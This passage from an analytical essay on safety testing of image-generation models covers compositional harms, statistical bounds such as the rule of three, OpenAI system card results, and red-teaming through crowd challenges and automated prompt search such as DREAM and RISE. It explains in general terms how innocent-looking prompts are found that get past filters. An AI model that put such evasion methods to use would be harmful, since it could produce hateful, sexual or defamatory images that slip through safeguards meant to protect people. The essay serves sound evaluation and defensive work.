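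If this holds for commercial models, whose training data is very varied, they should be able to draw a huge number of combinations they have never seen. But Sethi and colleagues also found exceptions that are hard to predict. When asked for new combinations of a shape and a number of objects, their models drew the right shape only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the combinations. In another model, accuracy on familiar shapes fell from 100% to 32% when the request included an unfamiliar position. No current theory predicts which combinations a large model will draw, so developers have to try them.

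### Harm that no single part contains

Testing each concept separately would miss some harmful images even if the model drew every combination faithfully, because a combination can be harmful when none of its parts are. The caption "Always late" is harmless under a picture of a train but insulting under a picture of people of one nationality. A portrait of a real mayor is fine, and so is a drawing of somebody accepting an envelope of cash, but a realistic picture of the mayor accepting the envelope is a false accusation. Context can also make a harmful concept acceptable. A hate symbol on a family's front door is a threat, but the same symbol in a museum case is educational. Approving the symbol by itself would therefore allow the threatening image, while banning it would also block the educational one.

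*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) treats harmful combinations of safe concepts as a separate kind of failure, and tests for it with about 20,000 prompts built on 51 pairs of such concepts. The study found that some weaker models look safe only because they fail to draw the combination. Stronger models draw what the prompt describes, so they produce harmful images more often. The problem also appeared when users edited pictures or merged several into one.

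*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend from eight open models and 6,432 prompts that ask for risky content. A prompt succeeded if at least one of two images was risky. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, scored 79% on average and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 92%. For scenes of theft, which depend on how people and objects relate to each other, the early model scored 73% and HiDream, the most capable of the eight, scored 96%. But the researchers had discarded prompts that failed to produce risky images on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which favours high scores for those two, and the early model scored highest of all for explicit pornography. Still, it makes sense that harms which depend on arrangement would increase as models get better at arranging things. A combination that passed testing on last year's model may fail on this year's for that reason alone.

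The parts can also be whole pictures. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) give an example from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either scene is ordinary by itself, but together they convey an antisemitic message.

Leng and colleagues tested whether current models would produce such sequences. They took 55 hateful stories from public posts on the message board 4chan and adapted each into prompts for two to five pictures, each unremarkable on its own. They requested these sequences in two languages and three styles from five Google and OpenAI models. Their 4,950 attempts produced 4,717 complete sequences. Human annotators judged that each model conveyed the hateful story in more than 80% of its complete sequences, and GPT Image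 2 in 99%. Newer models conveyed it more often than their predecessors. Ordinary users will see much lower rates, because the researchers selected every story for its hateful message. The researchers also used the models through the interface for programmers, and a consumer product may have other safeguards. But the result shows that a model can produce a hateful sequence even when every picture in it would pass a test individually.

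### Visual synonyms

Testers who check each concept separately also assume that each one has a name they can test. OpenAI uses the term "visual synonym" for a phrase that describes something that looks like a forbidden thing without naming that thing, and gives the example of "red liquid" for blood. The two terms mean different things, but a picture of red liquid can look exactly like a picture of blood.

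A developer can list most of the words for blood, but not everything that looks like blood. Blocking "red liquid" would also block pictures of paint, juice and cough syrup. Whether a viewer sees blood depends on the rest of the scene. A red puddle looks like paint beside an overturned paint tin, but like blood beside an injured person. So testers again have to check combinations, and they learn very little from checking "red liquid" on its own.

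### Innocent wording and unsafe pictures

Text-to-image models sometimes add harmful content that the prompt did not explicitly ask for. Hao and Srinivasan (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, call this harm amplification. They measure the harm in the picture relative to what the user typed. They argue that harm amplification may be a greater risk than deliberate misuse, because the affected users have no reason to expect anything harmful.

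Park and colleagues suggest one way unrequested content could arise. Image models often draw a red strawberry when the user asks for a yellow one, probably because captions seldom mention that strawberries are red. To imitate this, the researchers hid the word "red" in some captions of red triangles. As they hid it more often, the triangles the model drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and then red, because it had learned redness as part of being a triangle. The researchers did not study harmful content, but a model could in the same way learn to associate, say, women with revealing clothes, and then apply that association to a prompt that mentions only a woman.

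Measured rates of harm from innocent wording vary widely, partly because researchers mean different things by "innocent". *ART* (2024) presents an automatic red-teaming system that searches for safe prompts that produce harmful images. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Ma, Han and colleagues ran it on four open models as a baseline for their own newer system. They counted an attempt as successful when the prompt appeared safe but the picture was harmful. They used three programs as judges: Gemma 3, a general model that can read pictures; LLaVA Guard, a specialized safety model; and SafeSearch, Google's commercial image-screening service.

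| Model under test | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.3% | 15.9% | 0.05% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 21.4% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.1% | 34.4% | 1.6% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 43.8% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

The first two models have had extra safety training, and their attack success rates were roughly half those of the other two when Gemma 3 and LLaVA Guard judged the images. But the other two are newer and different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the training. The choice of judge made a far bigger difference. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, Gemma 3 gave a rate 28 times as high as SafeSearch did. All these rates come from a search that aims at failures, so they don't describe ordinary use. The standard for calling a prompt "safe" was also loose, since some of the examples that Ma and colleagues print plainly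 ask for frightening or bloody scenes.

*Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 study by Qu and colleagues, used 434 prompts written by real users. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from these prompts, and 45.5% were risky. But the prompts concern pornography, violence, disturbing scenes and hate speech, so this rate doesn't measure the risk from innocent requests either. Zhang and colleagues add that prompts in older collections are often so unclear that the risky pictures come largely from ambiguity and chance. The best guide to innocent requests is still the rate of about 1% that Friedrich and colleagues measured on safe prompts. It is much lower than the other rates, but it applies to the requests most people make.

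### Are most harms simple and visible?

A developer could accept all of this and still defend separate tests by arguing that most harmful pictures are harmful for one simple reason that anyone can see in the finished picture. If so, testers don't need to work through the combinations that might produce such pictures.

Checking each concept separately largely works for nudity and gore. An open wound is visible in the picture whatever the prompt was, so a tester can judge the picture alone. People disagree about whether the policy should allow medical illustrations and classical paintings, but testers can settle that in advance.

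However, a harm that is simple to recognize in a picture may have a complicated cause in the prompt. Nudity is one visible feature, but it may appear unrequested only when a particular subject, setting, style and seed are combined. Nobody has counted how many input factors combine to produce harmful images, as NIST did for failures of ordinary software. The visibility of nudity is therefore a good reason to check every picture before it reaches the user, but a much weaker reason to trust a short test before release.

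Deception doesn't fit the argument. Nothing visible is wrong in the picture of the mayor with the envelope. To recognize the harm, a judge has to know who the person is and that the event never happened. Such pictures need only two parts, a person and a scene, so two-way coverage would in principle include them. But nobody can list all the real people a user might name or all the events a user might invent.

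Hateful content falls somewhere in between. A slur written across a picture is easy to see, but hate is harder to detect in the sequences of pictures that Leng and colleagues collected. The best of the programs designed to screen for unsafe content flagged 34.9% of these sequences, and a strong general model flagged 67.5%. The figure rose to 80.2% when the researchers had a model describe the complete set of pictures before judging it.

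Other harms depend on what happens to a picture after the model makes it. Someone can generate a pleasant street scene, add an insulting caption in another program and post the result. The model never receives the caption, and the picture is harmless without it, so even testing every prompt with every seed would not reveal the problem.

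## What does a clean test result prove?

Developers can't test every combination or predict the result of a combination from its parts, but they can test a random sample, as pollsters do. A thousand random images give an equally good estimate of the violation rate whether there are a billion possible images or 10^371. The size of the sample does limit how rare a failure the test can rule out.

### The rule of three

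Suppose a developer generates *n* images from prompts picked at random from real requests, and a judge finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *q*, each image is acceptable with probability 1 − *q*, and all *n* are acceptable with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The developer can reject any value of *q* that would make a clean result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest value that survives is the solution of

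(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three and call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. The bound is a limit, not an estimate, so after 3,000 clean images the true rate could be zero or just under one in 1,000, and the test can't distinguish the two.

| Clean images | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a week that the bound allows, at 4 billion images |
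|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 40 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 4,000 |
| 12 billion | 1 in 4 billion | 1 |

A large company could easily generate the 3 million images in the third row, but judging them would take longer. A person who spent five seconds on each image would need about 4,200 hours, or two working years. The bound also assumes that every verdict is right. If the judge misses half of all violations, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

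The test in the last row is infeasible because it would take 12 billion images, as many as everyone on OpenAI's services generates in three weeks. To rule out more than one violation over any period of use, a developer needs a clean test with three times as many images as users generate in that period.

The bound also rises quickly when a test finds violations. One violation among *n* images raises it from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. A developer who finds a violation will naturally fix the cause and run the test again. If the second run is clean but uses the same prompts, the rule of three no longer applies, because the developer has adapted the product to those prompts and needs new prompts to get a valid bound. Testing many versions causes a similar problem. A version whose true rate is exactly 3/*n* has a one in twenty chance of passing, so if a developer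 tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for such software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

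Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and engineers multiply the versions' failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

Multiplying the miss rates of a safety stack's layers gives an estimate of how often violating images get past all of them, but only if the layers fail independently. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, reports a test in which the model made 685 violating images from prompts designed to cause violations. The check on prompts missed 156 of them and the check on images missed 87. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both, but 27 did. The estimate was not far off, but a test of this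 size can't confirm the independence a developer would need to claim a rate of one in a million by multiplication.

### One prompt, many draws

The same arithmetic applies to a single prompt. If a prompt gives a violation with 1% of seeds, a tester who runs it once has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The 25 images per prompt that the *FailureAtlas* researchers used would reveal the problem 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, the tester needs

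*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so 299 images. For a test set of 3,000 prompts, that comes to almost 900,000.

Generating more images from the same prompts does not enlarge the sample of prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a violation and the others never do. A developer who runs 3,000 random prompts with 1,000 seeds each gets 3 million images, and has a 74% chance that all of them are acceptable. Applying the rule of three to the number of images would then give an upper bound of one in a million, when the true rate is a hundred times higher. Three million different prompts with one seed each would produce about 300 violations. Generating many images from one prompt is the right way to examine that prompt, but a test of the overall rate should spread its images over as many prompts as possible.

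In April, OpenAI wanted to measure what share of violating images its checks caught. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 made too few violating images on the first run of 3,112 prompts to give a precise answer, so OpenAI reran the same prompts until it had 6,944 images, 464 of them violations. The extra runs made the measurement more precise but tested no new requests.

### OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and 2.6

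The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated September 8, 2026, reports on two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and compares both with Images 2.0. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce violations in every category it tracks, ran them through the whole product, and sorted the outcomes with software. Sunburst gave a safe image for 77.0% of the prompts, and the safety stack blocked another 21.9%. The remaining 1.09% produced unsafe images that the stack did not block. The table gives this last figure for each version and policy area.

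| Policy area | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
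| Other, such as religious figures | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Both new versions did better overall than the old one, but none of the differences in this table is statistically significant. In the sexual row, for example, the versions may differ by only a few images. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each area had, but 193 is the smallest number that fits the row's three percentages. With 193 prompts, the rates of 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% would mean one, two and four images.

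OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models failed and checks whether those failures split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If Sunburst's one failure and the old model's four were all on different prompts, the split is four to one. Five coin tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time, so a fall from four failures to one is weak evidence of improvement.

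Two models can differ in safety even when a test finds no statistically significant difference between them. If their true overall failure rates were 1.64% and 1.09%, and they failed independently, a developer would need about 7,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of a significant result, but the April test used 3,112.

The two zeros in the extremism row are the card's closest thing to a clean result. The row's other percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, since 2.56% is one in 39, the 15.4% that the safety stack blocked for the new versions is six, and the 20.5% it blocked for the old one is eight. This size is inferred, and a multiple of 39 would also fit. With 39 prompts, zero violations gives an upper bound of about 7.4% on the violation rate, so the model could still fail on about one such prompt in 14. With 78 prompts, the bound would be 3.8%. The old model's 2.56%, which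 looks like the worst result in its column, may have been a single image.

In the sexual row, Sunburst gave a safe image for only 10.4% of prompts, and the safety stack blocked 89.1%. The low final figure depends almost entirely on this blocking, so it would not hold for the same model with weaker checks.

In November, OpenAI published a system card for Images 2.6, and Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) reports its main results. OpenAI used 3,077 adversarial prompts, and unsafe images got past the safeguards for 1.72% of them (53 images) with the new Sunburst and 2.14% (66 images) with the new Flare. If we treat the prompts as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% range for Sunburst is about 1.3% to 2.2%.

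Both figures are higher than those in the September card, but this is weak evidence that the models had become less safe. OpenAI also compared them with the 2.5 versions and found no significant overall difference, and figures from different cards are hard to compare. In April, 27 of the 3,112 prompts for Images 2.0 ended in an unsafe image that got past the checks, a rate of 0.87%. In September, the same model was used as the baseline, and its rate was 1.64%. The prompts, the judge or the safeguards may have changed in between, and any of these could affect the result as much as a new model does.

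### Do the test prompts resemble real ones?

Every bound in this section so far assumes that the test prompts have the same mix as the prompts people will use. OpenAI's test prompts are adversarial, so they don't meet this assumption, and the company warns in all three cards that its test rates differ from the rates users encounter. Ordinary requests almost certainly fail less often, but the test can't establish how much less. At 4 billion images a week, a rate of 0.01% means 400,000 violations and a rate of 0.0001% means 4,000.

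The effect of the mix is easy to write down. If prompts of type *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of all use and give violations at a rate *q*ᵢ, the overall rate is

*q* = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + *w*₃*q*₃ + …

A test measures this sum using each prompt type's share of the test set. When the shares change, *q* changes too, even if the model stays the same. If no type of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the true rate is at most ten times the rate in the test. But when people start using a type of prompt that the test left out, no multiple of the old bound is guaranteed to hold.

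A company with an existing product can approximate the right mix of test prompts by sampling its users' past requests. This works well for steady demand, such as birthday cards and product photographs, and is probably the best available basis for a bound on violations in ordinary use. It works less well for requests that suddenly become popular. If a new kind of request catches on after release and soon accounts for 0.1% of images, and 1% of those images are violations, there would be 40,000 violations a week at OpenAI's scale, ten times the limit that a clean test of 3 million images seemed to imply.

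*ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a prompt that people shared widely because it gave funny results. No sample of requests from before the trend would have contained it. Researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a slightly altered version made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures, although the wording didn't specify what the pictures should show. OpenAI added safeguards against the trend, but the researchers reported that further small changes still produced disturbing images.

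New features also change what a model produces, so a bound from a test of still pictures doesn't extend to the animated GIFs in Images 2.6. Arab 48 reports OpenAI's warning that an animation can break the rules through its movement or the order of its frames even when no single frame does. OpenAI set stricter limits on some GIFs than on still pictures and acknowledged that such violations remain hard to detect.

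Attackers deliberately break the assumption that prompts after release will come in the same proportions as in the test. They look for prompts that produce harmful images and reuse them, so a type of prompt that was one in a billion in the test can make up everything an attacker sends. An attacker who keeps using a prompt that always produces a harmful image has a violation rate of 100%, however low the average is for everyone else.

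Even a test with adversarial prompts can't establish an upper limit on attackers' success rate if the set of prompts is fixed. The security company White Circle tested image models with an automated attack designed to produce nudity. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, the attack succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on the Flare version of Images 2.5 and 3.3% on the older Images 2.0. OpenAI's own test for sexual content ranked the two models in the opposite order, with 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0.

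The numbers are not directly comparable because White Circle counted an attempt as a success if at least one of three images broke the rules. Its 7.8% success rate therefore means that between 2.6% and 7.8% of individual images broke them. OpenAI's difference was also too small to be significant. Still, a developer who read only one of the tests would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

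When a test does turn up violations, their pattern contains information about the kinds that it missed. Alan Turing worked out a way to use this information while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before is

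*P*(new type) ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

Say a developer generates 10,000 images from a random sample of real requests and finds 30 violations. The developer sorts them by cause into 11 types. One type appears 11 times, another appears seven times, three appear twice each and six appear once each. The chance that the next image will be a violation of a new type is then about 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%. The total violation rate is about 0.3%, so roughly one future violation in five will be of a type the developer has never seen.

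If any given image had been the last to arrive, it would have shown a new type of violation only if no other image in the test showed that type. This is true of exactly six of the 10,000 images. Since the images arrived in random order, the chance that the next one shows a new type should be about 6 in 10,000.

This helps a developer estimate what fixing the known problems can achieve. If the developer in the example eliminated all 11 types, and the fixes caused no new failures, the remaining rate would be about 0.06%, or 2.4 million violations in 4 billion images a week.

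The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because six is a small count. It also depends on how finely the developer sorts the violations. A developer who treated each of the 30 violations as its own type would conclude that all future violations will be of new types. One who used only the nine policy areas in OpenAI's card might find no type that appeared just once, and would then get an estimate of zero. Two violations should count as the same type if one repair would prevent both. After a test with no violations, *f*₁ is also zero, but this does not prove that the model will never produce one. The rule of three gives the proper upper limit on the violation rate.

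The method also can't reliably predict the results of much larger tests. Good and George Toulmin extended it in 1956 to predict how many new types a longer test would find, but their formula becomes unstable when the additional test is larger than the original one. A developer with 10,000 test images could use it to predict how many new types would appear in another 10,000, but not in a week of 4 billion.

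### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Reaching further requires more information from each test than a pass or a fail. Two groups have tried this with language models.

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, presented one method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in the test. They then look at how the highest probability in the test grows as the number of queries increases. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests a regular pattern. If *p*ₙ is the highest probability among *n* queries, then approximately

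−ln *p*ₙ = *C* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *C* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the worst queries in the test.

In an invented example of the formula, the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million (10^6) attempts, and the worst of 1,000 queries does so once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries reduces it by a third. It would then be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. At that point the worst query would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. Users would soon notice it, even though a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have been clean.

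Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries, for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. They found that the forecasts could predict risks at up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. That is a large improvement on the rule of three, but unlike that rule, the forecasts depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. They fail if the pattern changes beyond the range of the test, for instance because a rare type of query behaves unlike all the others. They still need test queries that resemble real ones.

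In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested ways to estimate how often random text from a known source would make a small language model output a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lay between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured these probabilities directly with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

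One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that lead to the rare token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes some input a thousand times as common as normal, each hit from that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other family fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often they would reach the values that produce the token. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling can't count what the search misses, so its estimate will be too low if the rare output has several unrelated causes and the search finds only one.

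No published study appears to have applied either approach to harmful images. Part of the difficulty is calculating the probability of an unsafe picture. A language model assigns a probability to every token, so researchers can calculate the probability of a given answer without waiting for the model to produce it. A diffusion model doesn't give a probability for "an unsafe picture". An image model that works token by token gives a probability for any particular grid of tokens, but too many different grids show the same violation for anyone to add up their probabilities. Wu and Hilton also needed an exact description of the input distribution, and none exists for the requests of ChatGPT's users.

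A developer could get around the first problem by running 1,000 prompts with 10,000 seeds each. This would reveal even prompts that fail only once in several thousand images, and the developer could then use the worst prompts to make the kind of forecast that Jones and colleagues make. However, the developer would have to generate and judge 10 million images.

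## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

A random sample of requests can show how often a model fails in ordinary use, but it will usually miss a failure that needs an unusual prompt. Red-teamers have a better chance of finding such failures, because a person who thinks of the right prompt may need to try it only once. However, their results cannot be used to estimate how often the model fails.

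### Successful and failed searches

A single harmful image proves that the model can fail, no matter how strange the prompt was or how many attempts came before it, provided the judge is right about the image. A search that finds none proves much less, because the testers may not have tried the prompts that would produce one.

How much it proves depends on the search's coverage, *c*, which here means the chance that the search would have found the failure if it existed. If the testers thought beforehand that the failure existed with probability *p*, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

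*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

Suppose the probability *p* that a model has a particular failure is 50% before testing, and red-teamers search for the failure without finding it. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the failure if it existed, the probability drops to 9%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability drops to 47%, so the testers have learned almost nothing.

Testers rarely know *c*, but they can estimate it by having two teams search the same model independently. Suppose the first team finds 40 kinds of violation, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the kinds the first team missed, its 30 kinds are 30% of the total, so there are about 100 in all. The two teams together have found 58 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true total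 is probably higher than 100, because both teams will tend to find the same easy violations. OpenAI's system cards for DALL·E 3 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 contain no estimate of this kind.

### Expert teams

In 2022, some of the 23 members of OpenAI's red team for DALL·E 2 advised the company to release the model without the ability to draw faces. OpenAI kept that ability but at first told early users not to share realistic faces publicly. Quaye and colleagues point out that OpenAI also acknowledged doing too little testing for harmful images from innocent prompts.

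A year later, OpenAI credited 16 outside testers for their work on DALL·E 3. They found that the model could make realistic pictures of events that never happened and draw public figures whom the prompt described without naming. It was not very good at forging official documents. They judged that it added little risk of helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, partly because its scientific pictures were inaccurate in every field they tried.

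This last finding is more convincing than most negative results because the testers could explain it. A model that draws molecules wrongly is a poor source of instructions, whatever the prompt. But the explanation holds only while models remain inaccurate. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with the biology and hacking questions it normally uses for language models. The model wrote its reasoning and answers as text inside pictures, and OpenAI graded the answers. Neither version reached what OpenAI calls "High" capability, but the company still applied the biological safeguards it uses for models at that level.

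OpenAI also ran a trial of DALL·E 3 with early users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. About 3,500 images contained public figures, including some that users had not asked for, which matched the red team's findings. The trial also found nudity in medical scenes. In response, OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse more requests for public figures, lengthened its blocklist, and added a check on finished images.

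OpenAI then tested these changes in two ways. First, it used 500 prompts, written by a language model, that asked for public figures. The early version produced public figures in 2.5% of the resulting images, and the release version produced none. Second, it reused 500 trial prompts that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% of these, or three or four prompts, still did, so testing with only the artificial prompts would have missed the remaining failures.

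What testers find can differ from what users find in ways that also matter for safeguards. OpenAI built a classifier to detect sexual images and measured how often it would score a randomly chosen sexual image above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. The first version scored 98.4% on a test set named after the red team, so it looked nearly finished on that set alone, but it scored only 63.7% on images from the trial. Better training data and settings raised the score on the trial images to 85.1% and barely changed the score on the red team's set.

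### Opening the search to the public

In Adversarial Nibbler, Google and several universities tried to get more kinds of people to search for harmful pictures. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. If a harmless-looking prompt produced a harmful picture, the participant could submit the pair and describe what was wrong. Five professional raters checked each pair. The participant earned a fifth of a point for each rater who thought the prompt was safe and the picture unsafe, and could earn a bonus for variety.

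In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. Quaye and colleagues collected more than 10,000 prompt-image pairs that software had labeled for safety, and about 1,500 submissions that people had labeled. In half of the submissions, the participants said they had used no particular attack, so many failures didn't require a clever trick.

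Participation was more concentrated than these numbers suggest. One enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total, and made 37% of the submissions. The median participant tried seven. Website statistics suggest that about 70% of participants were in North America and Europe, and hardly any were in Africa.

The submissions were hard for automatic filters. The researchers ran them through proprietary safety classifiers and compared the results with the verdicts of five raters, counting a prompt or picture as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe. The text classifiers missed 504 of 731 unsafe prompts, or 69%, and 87% of those 504 had produced an unsafe picture. The image classifiers missed about 14% of the unsafe pictures. Another 657 prompts were safe according to both the raters and the classifiers, but 64% of them had led to unsafe pictures, and a prompt filter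 that matched human judgment exactly would have let all of these through.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because participants submitted only what had already gone wrong.

The checking may also have discarded some of what the crowd found. Participants reported stereotypes in 407 submissions, but at least three raters saw one in only 3 submissions. For sexual images the counts were much closer, at 821 and 769. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and note that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. The participants may have reported too much, or the raters may have missed insults that were obvious to the people they targeted.

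The organisers ran a second round in Sub-Saharan Africa from October 2023 to January 2024, with events in Ghana and Nigeria. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, report that 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in the region, and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Some prompts used local slang or switched between English and an African language. Only 127 of 3,716 prompts, about 3%, were in African languages such as Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Hausa, so prompts in these languages remain mostly untested.

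The round also changed which pictures counted as unsafe. Some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe, because people in their area associate cats with witchcraft and the picture could frighten children. A tester in California could see nothing to report in the same picture. Testing more prompts would not have caught this problem if everyone judging the pictures came from the same place.

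### Automated search

Software can try many more prompts than a crowd, but it doesn't necessarily try very different ones. Most automated methods start from an example prompt, or seed, written by a person. The software generates a picture, a judge scores it, and the software alters the prompt to improve the score. It repeats this until it gets a violation or runs out of attempts, then starts again with another seed.

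*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this kind of search stays near its starting points. Each step changes the prompt only a little, so the result resembles the starting prompt. The software also keeps no record of earlier runs, so it can explore the same small region repeatedly and retry ideas that have already failed. Some methods are also slow. One takes about 30 minutes on a powerful graphics processor to find a single prompt, so finding a thousand would take one processor about three weeks.

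DREAM is an attempt to learn the whole range of prompts that cause violations in a given system. Li and colleagues train a language model to write the prompts, and each result adjusts the language model itself, so what it learns from one prompt influences all the later ones. If *q*(*x*) is the unknown probability of prompt *x* among the prompts that fail, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the language model writes it, training tries to minimise

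*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = average of log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)), over prompts *x* drawn from *p*

This quantity is zero when the two distributions are identical. Nobody has a representative sample of failing prompts, so the researchers have to use a score for how harmful the pictures look in place of *q*. They also reward variety directly, because a language model rewarded only for success can settle on a few prompts that work and write variations on them.

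Li and colleagues tested DREAM on five safety-trained image models and four filters. It had a higher success rate than ten existing methods, and its prompts were about as varied as collections written by people. They don't claim to have found every failing prompt, and say the only general way to be sure of that is to try every prompt. They aim for a varied and representative subset, reasoning that training a model against a moderate number of diverse prompts often protects it against many similar ones.

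Red-teaming results from one system may be a poor guide to another. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, tried 2,048 of DREAM's published prompts on commercial models. A program judged that 0.8% succeeded on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. But the prompts came from searches on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a new search on the commercial models might have found more that succeeded.

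Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle also reran several older methods. One mostly recombined pieces of its human-written seeds, and found nothing when given simpler seeds. Two others succeeded with 8% and 13% of images when the filter was lenient, but both rates dropped to zero when the researchers made the filter stricter without changing the image model.

On commercial models, methods with published success rates of up to about 30% almost never succeeded under stricter judging. White Circle's own method, RISE, reached up to 13% on the same models. The comparison may favor RISE, because White Circle had an interest in making its method look good and had to reconstruct some of the competing ones. But people confirmed the violations RISE found, so a developer who had run only the older methods could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the safeguards were holding.

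### A fixed test set and a fresh search

The same problem arises when a developer compares a new model with an old one. OpenAI's own test and the White Circle test that EURweb reported in October 2026 ranked Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 Flare in opposite orders, as the table shows.

| | OpenAI's test | White Circle's test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A fixed set, the same for both models | New prompts from an automated search |
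| Kind of image | Sexual content that breaks OpenAI's policy | Nudity |
| What counts as a failure | An unsafe image that the safeguards don't block | At least one violating image in three attempts |
| Images 2.0 | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.04% | 7.8% |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. The fall in OpenAI's figures is not statistically significant, while the rate in White Circle's figures more than doubled. White Circle's figures for Google's models show a similar rise, from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. But older models aren't always safer, as DALL·E 3 had a rate of 13.3%.

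White Circle's increase could still be partly chance. In the September paper, the final stage of a search had a budget of 1,500 images, or three for each of 500 prompts. With 500 independent prompts per model, a rise from 3.3% to 7.8% would be very unlikely to occur by chance, but with 100 it easily could. The real uncertainty is larger because the software generates many of the prompts from the same few ideas, so they are not fully independent. The new model will also look worse if the software happens to find one good idea for it and none for the old one.

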